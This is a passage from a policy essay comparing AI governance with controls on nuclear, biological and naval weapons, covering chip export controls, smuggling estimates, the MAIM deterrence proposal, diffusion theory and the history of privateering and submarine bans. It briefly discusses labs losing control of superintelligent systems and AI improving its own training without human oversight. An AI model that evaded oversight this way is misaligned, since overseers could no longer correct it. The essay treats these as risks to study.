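| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
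| 18 | 66 | 42 | 24 |

The difference quadruples in a year, even though the rival is always exactly six months behind, reaching both 18 and 42 six months after the leader. Epoch AI and AISI have found a roughly steady gap in months, but the gap in ability could still be growing fast. How reassuring it is that open models stay only a few months behind therefore also depends on how much AI improves in those months.

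Several things could stop the process. AI can write code quickly, but researchers still have to wait for large computers to test their ideas, so they may not get much more done. New ideas may also become harder to find. If progress in the example stopped at 42, the rival would catch up in month 18. The leader might also choose to slow down because its engineers no longer trusted what they were building.

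Copying is probably the most important check on the leader's advantage. The House chairs believe that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities that its companies extracted from American models. One way to do this, called distillation, is to train a new model on the answers of a better one. A rival that can copy doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research, so the time by which it trails may shrink even while the leader accelerates. But if the leader used its best models only for its own research, distillation would become much harder, and the rival would need spies to copy them.

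The published data show no runaway lead so far. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is hard to believe if much of their progress comes from copying closed models, since copying alone can't put them ahead. But these comparisons cover only released models, so they would miss the early stages of a lead if a company kept its best models unreleased.

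### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to both spread power and concentrate it. They fear that terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors", will use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids. They also fear that one powerful state will pull far ahead of the others by building superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

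They distinguish two advantages such a state might gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower rivals without affecting their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the deterrents as well, perhaps because AI could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher. They would use denial against rogue actors but rely on deterrence between superpowers.

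Suppose Chinese intelligence learned that an American laboratory was close to superintelligence. China would suffer along with everyone else if the laboratory lost control of its system, and would depend on American goodwill for its survival if the laboratory kept control. Beijing would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and could try anything from a covert cyberattack on the model's training to a missile strike on the data centre. American leaders could foresee this and might decide not to attempt the breakthrough. The threat of American sabotage would restrain China in the same way.

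Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

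A serious weakness of the nuclear comparison is that MAIM requires a government to attack first, in peacetime, based on its judgment of a rival's research. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate against an attack that radar and satellites can detect. AI models improve gradually, and no obvious event marks the point at which a rival should act. A government might wait until it was too late, or bomb a data centre that was training a harmless commercial product. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy.

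Sabotage may also achieve little. A company can keep copies of its work in several places, and bombing a building doesn't destroy what its researchers know. The attack might delay the project by months, but the target would then have better defences and a grievance against the attacker. AISI's results suggest that covert sabotage is becoming easier, since a model that can break into a company could presumably break into an AI laboratory. But the laboratory would be using the same kind of model, and probably a better one, to search for its own weaknesses.

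Two of the paper's recommendations conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors want laboratories to guard their models and research against theft, but deterrence works only if rivals know what the laboratories are doing. Inspections that revealed the size of a training run without exposing the model might reconcile these aims, but superpowers on the verge of sabotaging each other are unlikely to have the trust that such inspections would need.

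Finally, if Fearon is right that nuclear-armed states will stay too dangerous to invade, whatever AI their enemies have, the case for MAIM is weaker. A Chinese government that trusted its nuclear weapons to deter an invasion would have much less reason to risk war over a data centre. American leaders might then doubt China's threat and continue the race, although the race would also matter less. MAIM is more convincing as an account of why a race for superintelligence could lead to war than as a way to prevent that war.

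### Racing as a trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from similar assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and conclude that the United States should not race at all. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if American leaders believe this, they should expect Chinese leaders to believe it too. Racing would therefore raise the risk of the pre-emptive attack that worries Patell and Guest.

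Winning an AI race could also harm the United States. A rushed laboratory has less time to make sure it can control its system. If it did keep control, a handful of officials or executives would have power that courts and elections might no longer be able to check, which would endanger the American political system that racing was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman think the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather stop than race if it could be sure the other had stopped. In the simplest version of Root's model, by contrast, each side did better by sabotaging the other even when the other cooperated. If Katzke and Futerman are right, good ways of checking compliance might be enough to end the race, because neither side would want to cheat. If Root's simple version is closer to the truth, penalties would be needed as well.

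Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who expect superintelligence to decide everything. An official who expects AI to make the American armed forces 20 percent more effective can consistently favour a race, because China would hardly start a war over that. The argument is also weaker against someone convinced that China will race regardless. That person faces a choice between a dangerous race and a defeat that might be worse, and would need evidence about Chinese intentions, which the argument alone can't provide.

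If the argument is right, the leading power has a reason to hold back, but it is almost the reverse of Meselson's. He wanted to give up anthrax because it would be cheap enough for everyone to have, whereas Katzke and Futerman want to give up the AI race because winning it would be so valuable that rivals could not let one country do so.

### Which capabilities spread

Some uses of AI need only a fixed level of ability. A ransomware gang that wants to break into a hospital with outdated software needs a model good enough for that hospital, and it doesn't matter that OpenAI has a better one. Other uses are contests, in which success depends on being better than an opponent who is also improving. A copied model makes power more equal in the first kind of use but may do little in the second, because the opponent has kept improving.

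| Use of AI | While only a few developers have the capability | After open models match it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into badly protected networks | The developers, their governments and approved users gain | Criminals and weaker states gain |
| Breaking into well-defended networks | Governments with access gain | Depends on how much the defences have improved |
| Advice on making weapons | Developers can refuse or monitor requests | Small groups and weaker states gain, if they also have the materials and skill |
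| Replacing large amounts of human labour | Countries with many chips gain | Countries with many chips still gain most |
| Speeding up AI research | The leader's advantage may grow | Others speed up too, but possibly from further behind |

The premise that AI evens out power holds fairly well over six months to a year for uses that need only a fixed level of ability, which are also the uses most like a cheap weapon. It holds poorly for labour and for contests between well-equipped states, where copying does not remove the advantage of better models and more chips. Beyond a few years, much depends on whether AI progress speeds up further AI research, and there is too little public evidence to settle that.

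The leading country also influences which capabilities spread. If Chinese developers depend on American models as heavily as the House chairs believe, each American advance leads, some months later, to more capable models that anyone can download. Meselson made a similar assumption about anthrax, and it may fit AI better than it fit germs. If so, an American slowdown might delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by more than the invented five-point reduction in the earlier table suggests, at least until Chinese laboratories can make the same advances themselves.

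## The case for treating AI as a general-purpose technology

Some AI capabilities may spread like cheap weapons, but the same models also write software, read X-rays and answer customers' questions. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, think these civilian uses are a good reason not to govern AI as a weapon. In an AI Frontiers commentary, they respond to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. It has many more uses, it doesn't depend on a scarce ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold, and its strategic value grows gradually, whereas a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once.

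The table adds biological weapons, which Horowitz and Kahn leave out.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian uses of the same science | Electricity, medicine | Medicine, farming, food, industry | Most of the economy |
| Excludable input | Enriched uranium, plutonium | None | Advanced chips, in part |
| Strategic value | Very high from the first weapon | Low or uncertain | Grows with performance, perhaps with sudden jumps |

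### Breadth of use

Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and arguments about it always involve the bomb. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses of AI to be commercial or to help armies with tasks such as planning and maintenance. They take seriously the worry that AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but point out that having more people with physics doctorates also makes this easier, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

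Governments do occasionally regulate general-purpose fields of knowledge. In 2016 the UN Security Council ordered member states to stop teaching North Koreans advanced physics, among other subjects, where it could help their country's nuclear programme. The order did not affect other physics students. That supports Horowitz and Kahn's view that nobody should restrict a whole field of knowledge, but it also shows that governments can restrict a small part of one when they are frightened enough.

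AI's breadth of use clearly distinguishes it from biological weapons, but much less from biology, which brewers, farmers and drug companies all depend on. The Biological Weapons Convention leaves their work alone because it bans work for hostile purposes, not the science itself. The many uses of AI are a good argument against banning it, but following the biological model wouldn't require a ban.

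A clumsy rule also does more harm when a technology has many uses. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because users might be able to get around the models' safeguards against hacking. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

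Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the order locked most engineers at American AI laboratories out of their own companies' models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. This exaggerates the number locked out, since many people born abroad have become citizens. But locking out even far fewer engineers would have made it hard for Anthropic to fix the flaw that worried the government. The order would have done far less damage if it had covered only hacking, and only users whom Anthropic had not checked.

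### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this concentration is enough to control AI. Smugglers already get chips into China, Chinese companies will probably learn to make better ones, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. A trained model is also a file that people can copy and use without the chips that produced it.

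Biology has no excludable input, because microbes multiply and the equipment for growing them is common, yet governments still agreed to ban biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. The lack of such an input is therefore no reason to reject the comparison between AI and biological weapons. But the lack of a scarce ingredient is also one reason nobody could tell how much the Soviet Union was cheating. AI is probably easier to control than biology in this respect. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count the need for finite physical inputs as one real similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, although they think it will be nearly impossible to stop models from spreading once they are built.

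Access to uranium may also explain less about which countries built nuclear weapons than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany were on the list, but none of them built any. Australia has some of the largest uranium deposits in the world. These countries could have obtained the material, but alliances, treaties and domestic politics gave them reasons not to build weapons.

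#### The controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips across most of the world and controlled the parameters of some AI models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, then changed how it reviews applications to sell certain chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026), and Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing wanted its laboratories to buy Chinese chips, so it discouraged them from buying the H200, even though it was better than any Chinese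 chip they could get.

American export controls on chips had an obvious loophole. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this loophole on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Unless the customer is American, it also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for smugglers to divert them.

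Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the limit is low enough to hinder the training of a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot split a large customer between several buildings to stay under the limit. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

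The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unused control on model parameters. The United States now has strict controls on chips but no general control on the models trained on them. This makes practical sense, because customs officers can inspect shipments of chips but can do little about model downloads.

#### Smuggling

The best public estimate of chip smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is roughly 750,000 chips.

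Part of their evidence is public. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. This doesn't prove smuggling, because many ordinary servers take the same route legally. The prices are more suspicious, since servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues say that only AI servers cost that much. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

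Their total also depends on private sources that outsiders can't check. But even if it is twice the true figure, the controls have let a lot through. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source may be the United States itself, through re-exports. They also note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

#### What the controls have achieved

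Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls have failed. After three years of increasing restrictions, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the controls helped cause this by forcing Chinese developers to build cheap models that need few chips.

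OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so the figure is weak evidence about people who go directly to OpenAI or Google. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought every chip they wanted. If SemiAnalysis is right about the smuggling, those developers had hundreds of thousands of chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. Their progress may show that the United States enforced its controls poorly, not that chips don't matter.

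There are several signs that the controls hurt. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on export controls in the Cold War and today, describes equipment shortages that caused severe bottlenecks at Chinese chipmakers and left them with few usable chips. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, which companies would not pay if they could do without the chips. Nvidia was requiring partners that rent out its chips overseas to find 51 percent of that business outside China. After the November rule, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

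The controls have probably made Chinese AI more expensive and limited how much of it China can run, without keeping China from building good models. Some supporters hoped for more. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, says good controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use the most advanced AI, which is a more modest aim than stopping it. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that controls can gain time, but they don't think it will last, and they want governments to ask how to use it.

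The argument that AI's strategic value grows by degrees supports chip controls more than its proponents acknowledge. A single nuclear bomb changes so much that someone who smuggles out enough enriched uranium to build one has defeated the whole control system. If AI's value grows by degrees, leaky controls make more sense for chips than for uranium, because each smuggled chip adds only a little and a control that stops half the trade does about half the good.

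### When gradual gains have sudden effects

Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to aircraft carriers, machine guns and combustion engines, whose value depends on how well they perform. An old nuclear weapon still deters an invasion, while an old AI model has little use. Biological weapons also differ from nuclear weapons, since no country became a great power by acquiring its first stock of anthrax. The lack of a sudden jump in power therefore separates AI from nuclear weapons but not from biological ones, although AI may be worth far more to a state than biological weapons ever were.

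But a steady improvement in a model can produce a sudden change in what it can do. Suppose that a job takes 20 steps, that a mistake at any step ruins it, and that a model gets each step right with probability *s*. Its chance of finishing the job is *s*²⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model whose success rate on each step of a long job rises from 80 to 99 percent goes from almost always failing the whole job to usually completing it, even though it has become only somewhat better at each step. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only an illustration. Something similar may explain why one OpenAI model never got into the British government's simulated network and another, four months later, always did. An official who tracked only the average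 improvement would have had little warning of that change.

Horowitz and Kahn allow for one larger exception. Superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case AI would have an all-or-nothing value, but they call the idea "ambiguous and unproven". The most likely route to it is the automation of AI research, which could turn a steady lead of a few months into a growing lead in ability. To watch for this, Makrehchi suggests five tests of whether AI is still developing as earlier technologies did. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether computing power, energy and data still limit AI, and the black market in chips shows that for now they do.

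If the first of these tests failed, Horowitz and Kahn's argument from gradual value would fail too, and by then it would probably be too late to draft a treaty. A government that sees even a 10 percent chance of this has reason to prepare now. It can do so without treating today's AI as a weapon, for example by requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

### How nations rise

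Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the most developed theory of why a leading power should not contain a general-purpose technology. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) argues that a nation's rise depends more on how widely it uses the most important new technology, wherever it came from, than on inventing it and dominating the industry that grows up around it. Many people think invention and dominance of that industry matter more.

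Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution is the usual example of the first view, since the country invented machines such as the spinning jenny and dominated cotton textiles. Ding cites economic historians who think that Britain gained more from using iron machinery in many trades. France and other rivals had better schools for elite engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which taught practical skills to many more people. The United States overtook Britain in much the same way, by using machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although it did not make the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones.

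Ding thinks that AI will work like this too, and that the United States is in a good position. At least 159 American universities employed a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against 29 in China. This is a rough measure of how many universities in each country can train ordinary AI engineers. On an index of access to information and communication technologies, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. These figures are at least two years old, and a university with one published researcher may not train many engineers. But they cover engineer training and access to technology, which comparisons of the best models leave out.

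The theory implies that containing AI to protect the American lead could shrink that lead instead. Suppose that using AI throughout the economy adds one percentage point a year to growth. If American rules delayed this by five years, the American economy would end up about 5 percent smaller than it could have been. If export controls delayed it in China by one year, the Chinese economy would end up about 1 percent smaller. A policy that did both would set the United States back more than China, even though the export controls had worked as intended.

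This is a strong argument against renunciation but a much weaker one against denial, because keeping chips from Shanghai doesn't stop a dentist in Ohio from using AI. Ding argues that denial won't work, since no country managed to keep the foundations of an earlier industrial revolution to itself, and that it distracts Washington from training people. He would put the effort into community colleges and services that help small manufacturers adopt new methods.

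Ding's theory also casts doubt on the House chairs' alarm about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. If nations rise by using technology widely, these companies make the United States stronger by using good, cheap models, whatever Beijing intended. The models' popularity is therefore not by itself a victory for China, though hidden flaws in them may still be a danger.

The theory's main weakness here is that it explains changes in economic power over several decades. A country might adopt AI better than any other and still lose a war or suffer a disastrous cyberattack before the benefits arrived. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) answers part of this objection. It argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armed forces broadly and after a delay, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. Unlike electricity, however,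 AI could help attackers break into a power station's systems from another continent. Two industrial revolutions are also a small sample for predicting a third.

### Decades or years

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view by a different argument. They treat inventing better AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. They expect adoption to take decades because people have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganise, and laws have to change. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals.

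The main precedent for this view is electricity. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took about forty years, although the motors had worked from the beginning.

The economic evidence so far is consistent with slow adoption. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the companies that run the largest data centres to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, but AI revenues are lagging. Meanwhile, the best models can complete much longer tasks than the best models of a year ago could.

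Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to improve faster than companies can use them, so rapid progress in the models doesn't refute their view. But lagging revenues are only weak evidence that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Even if it were going to do so within five years, revenues might also lag for the first year or two while companies reorganised. The lag is stronger evidence against predictions that the transformation would already have happened.

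Two groups of users can also adopt AI without waiting for the rest of the economy. Criminals need no regulator's approval and have no staff to retrain, and British officials saw AI-assisted attacks rise sharply within a few months. AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies least to criminal attacks, which are the harms that most resemble a cheap weapon, and to AI companies' use of AI in research, which is the process most likely to give one country a decisive lead.

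Slow adoption may reduce the economic cost of some kinds of containment. If most companies need ten years to use existing models well, limiting the most advanced new models would cost the economy relatively little for the first few years. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who may have AI, partly because this concentrates it in a few companies, and that objection still applies. But a government can't easily argue both that the economy can hardly absorb the current models and that any delay to the next ones would be ruinous. The same reasoning weakens the case for denying the next models to China, since Chinese companies would also take years to use them well.

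Ding, like Narayanan and Kapoor, therefore gives strong reasons not to slow down the ordinary use of AI. Their arguments are much weaker as a case against regulating a new model that can break into almost any network, especially if little of its economic value depends on that ability.

### Controls on parts of a broad technology

Governments can regulate AI without trying to contain it. Horowitz and Kahn prefer ordinary regulation by standards. Graylin and Rosenwasser also want the United States to regulate its models at home while keeping them open to the world, and they point out that China already regulates its own. China requires developers to complete a government filing before publicly releasing a model that generates text or images, and they had done so for more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

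Calling AI a "general-purpose technology" doesn't rule out special controls. Doctors use radioactive materials to find and treat cancer, and many smoke alarms contain a tiny amount, yet governments closely guard uranium enrichment. Chemistry has at least as wide a range of uses. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make common plastics, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare to its inspectors any factory that makes more than 30 tonnes a year. In the United States, a school may grow harmless bacteria, but a laboratory needs federal registration to keep the Ebola virus. In all three fields, governments control a small part of the science strictly and leave most of it to ordinary regulation.

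Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects advanced AI to be governed like other information technologies. She finds that the internet, radio and automation have had at most "informal cooperative arrangements", while technologies that act physically, such as nuclear fission, chemical and biological agents, aircraft and spacecraft, have mostly ended up under treaties, some with inspectors. In her view, the harms of information technologies are hard to see and their uses are hard to separate, so leaders are reluctant to give up any national advantage.

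The pattern is real but has exceptions. Countries have divided up radio frequencies by binding treaty for over a century, because otherwise their signals would interfere. Autonomous weapons, which Dumbacher classes as physical, have only a political declaration. Governments seem to accept binding rules when they can see what they would gain, whether or not the technology is physical. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a city's water might persuade them to accept binding rules on AI sooner than arguments about whether AI counts as physical.

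A more serious problem is how to separate peaceful work from harmful work. An inspector can weigh phosgene and measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Neither AI nor biology has such a clear boundary, but a biologist at least handles a particular organism, which a government can put on a list. A government that wanted a similar list for AI would have to define dangerous abilities, test each new model for them, and test it again whenever someone found a better way to use it.

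The November rule on chips includes a small attempt to draw such a line. It exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can still rent thousands of advanced chips in Malaysia to decide which shoes to show its customers. The same chips could train a language model at night, and the data centre's owner would have to find out whether they did.

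## Weapons that threatened a leading power

In 1804 the American inventor Robert Fulton showed his submarine plans to Earl St Vincent of the British Admiralty. St Vincent called it "a mode of war which we who command the seas do not want" and added that Britain would lose that command if it worked. *The Washington Conference* (1922), a journal note on naval disarmament, quotes his reply. Meselson said much the same about anthrax a century and a half later.

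Leading powers notice when a weapon favours the weak, but it is less clear how often they act on this or whether acting helps them. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) summarises work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that powerful states have tried to restrain weapons that might upset the balance of power but have rarely succeeded.

### Privateering

A privateer was a private ship whose owner held a letter of marque, a government licence to capture enemy merchant ships and sell them. Investors paid for the ship and crew and took a share of the proceeds. A government with few warships could therefore raise a raiding fleet quickly and at almost no cost to itself.

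In the 1850s Britain had the most to lose from privateering because it had the largest navy and depended on overseas trade. The United States had the only merchant fleet comparable in size to Britain's, but its navy was small and weak. In *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, a review of a book by the historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer, Hattendorf (2015) describes American merchant ships as the country's main strategic weapon, because their owners could easily convert them into privateers. Most other countries had largely forgotten privateering. Lemnitzer concluded from the archives that Britain and its partners aimed their ban directly at the Americans.

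President Franklin Pierce argued in his *Second Annual Message* of December 1854 that a ban on privateers would put the United States at a disadvantage. The leading European navy was at least ten times the size of the American one, while the two countries' foreign trade was nearly equal. In a war without privateers, the enemy could therefore do ten times as much damage to American trade as the United States could do in return. Pierce thought agreeing to the ban would be no more reasonable than promising not to accept volunteers for the army.

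Lemnitzer (2014) writes in *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us* that war between Britain and the United States seemed close by 1856. (Brother Jonathan was a nickname for the United States.) Britain was prepared to grant neutral traders permanent rights, which the Americans had wanted for decades, if the United States gave up privateers. France turned this idea into a treaty for all countries at the congress that ended the Crimean War.

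ICRC's *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* gives the text of the Declaration of Paris, a treaty with only four rules. The first abolishes privateering. The next two protect enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, except for contraband such as arms. The last makes a blockade valid only if there are enough ships to enforce it. A country had to accept all four, so the United States could not join to protect neutral trade and still keep its privateers.

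Lord Clarendon, the foreign secretary, defended the bargain in the House of Lords in May 1856, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *International Maritime Law*. Britain had given up its claim to seize enemy goods from neutral ships in return for the abolition of privateers, which Clarendon called "more than an equivalent". He argued that steam had made privateers more dangerous, because most British trade still moved under sail and could not escape even a small steamship. Britain had also conceded less than it seemed, since Clarendon said it could not have upheld the claim against every other maritime power. Lord Carnarvon replied that the Americans had already refused to give up privateers, so Britain had made the concession for something it would not get.

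Carnarvon was right about the Americans. William Marcy, the secretary of state, answered that the United States would give up privateers only if navies also stopped capturing private property at sea. The offer was clever because it applied the humanitarian argument against privateers to the Royal Navy as well. Merchants in the German port of Bremen campaigned for it, several governments liked it, and Hattendorf writes that it nearly isolated Britain. But it would have deprived Britain of its best means of hurting an enemy's economy, so the British resisted until a new American president suspended the talks.

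The American position changed abruptly in 1861. The seceding southern states planned to license privateers, and the government in Washington now had the larger navy and a merchant fleet exposed to attack. It offered to sign the declaration as it stood, hoping the other members would treat southern privateers as unlawful. In *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward*, a dispatch from that year, the American minister in Paris reported that Britain and France would accept only if the signature had no bearing on the war. The United States withdrew its offer. This suggests that American policy on privateers depended largely on whether the country was the stronger or weaker side.

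Forty-five nations eventually joined the declaration. The United States never did, but it has not commissioned a privateer since the War of 1812, and it accepted the ban by implication in 1961, according to the naval historian Michael Crawford. The ban rid Britain, the leading power, of privateers, but navies took over the attacks on merchant ships, and British trade remained as tempting a target as before. In the American Civil War, a few Confederate cruisers drove northern merchant ships from the seas, and the ban did not cover them because they were government warships.

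### The submarine

In the First World War, Germany used submarines to attack merchant ships, as privateers had once done. In April 1917 alone, the submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, mostly bound to or from British ports, and some British leaders feared that the country would run out of food. Britain had the strongest surface fleet in the world but could not stop a weaker navy from attacking its trade.

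Britain therefore favoured abolishing the submarine at the Paris peace conference in 1919. American naval planners defended the weapon as legitimate but would have accepted abolition if everyone agreed to it, according to the Naval Submarine League. France and Italy opposed abolition. Britain tried again at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, where the five largest naval powers met to limit their fleets.

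*Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, a 1927 U.S. Naval Institute article, shows how little support Britain had for abolishing submarines. France, Italy and Japan opposed it outright. The United States came to the conference proposing to allow itself and Britain 90,000 tons of submarines each, more than either had in service. It later suggested 60,000 tons each, with France, Italy and Japan frozen at their existing levels. France had about 31,000 tons and responded by demanding 90,000, according to a December 1921 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Arthur Balfour, the British delegate, then said that Britain would build as many small warships as it needed to hunt submarines. The conference set no limit on submarines.

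France had a reasonable grievance, because the conference allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and France only 175,000. Submarines let France pose a threat without battleships. According to The Spectator (1922), Balfour objected that so many submarines, out of all proportion to France's battle fleet, were obviously meant for sinking merchant ships. Albert Sarraut, the French delegate, hinted in reply that France felt hurt because Britain, the United States and Japan had fixed its tonnage without considering its needs.

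Britain said it was making a sacrifice too. At a later conference, it argued that if submarines were defensive weapons, no country needed them more, but that it would still give them up "unreservedly", according to a summary of national positions by the Comms Museum. The offer was less generous than it sounded, because Britain would have kept the surface fleet that submarines threatened.

The Americans, Britain's only equals at sea, were the more important obstacle to a ban. An advisory committee to their delegation described the submarine as "particularly an instrument of weak naval powers", but still recommended a large American submarine force, partly because the navy was short of cruisers for scouting and partly to help hold distant possessions. The committee had to consider the western Pacific, where the United States was weak despite its overall strength.

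#### Rules in place of a ban

Since it could not abolish the submarine, the conference tried to regulate it. *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (Office of the Historian, 1922) would have required a submarine to order a merchant ship to stop, search it, and put everyone on board in safety before sinking it. Any officer who broke these rules would have been liable to trial "as if for an act of piracy", even if he was following orders. Another article banned the use of submarines against merchant shipping altogether, on the ground that submarines could not be used this way without breaking the rules. France signed but never ratified, so the treaty never took effect.

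The governments then dropped the complete ban. Their 1930 treaty, which they confirmed in a 1936 protocol, instead required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. In its entry *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), the Swedish legal database lagen.nu lists 53 parties, including every major naval power.

The rules collapsed in the Second World War. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that they were hard to keep because a submarine's only protection is staying unseen. If it surfaced to give a warning and collect the crew, even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it. Germany had tried to follow similar rules early in the First World War and had given up. The 1936 protocol required captains to follow them again, even though merchant ships were now better armed and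 had radios to call for help.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judgment, which the French history website PHDN reproduces, found that he had violated the protocol but did not base his sentence on the violation. The judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

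American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost. By then the United States was the strongest naval power in the world, and the "instrument of weak naval powers" was one of its most effective weapons. Today submarines carry much of the American nuclear arsenal. St Vincent and Balfour were right that the submarine threatened a dominant surface fleet, but they did not foresee how useful it would become to the country with that fleet. A leading power that gets a weapon banned because it helps weaker rivals may later want that weapon itself.

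### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

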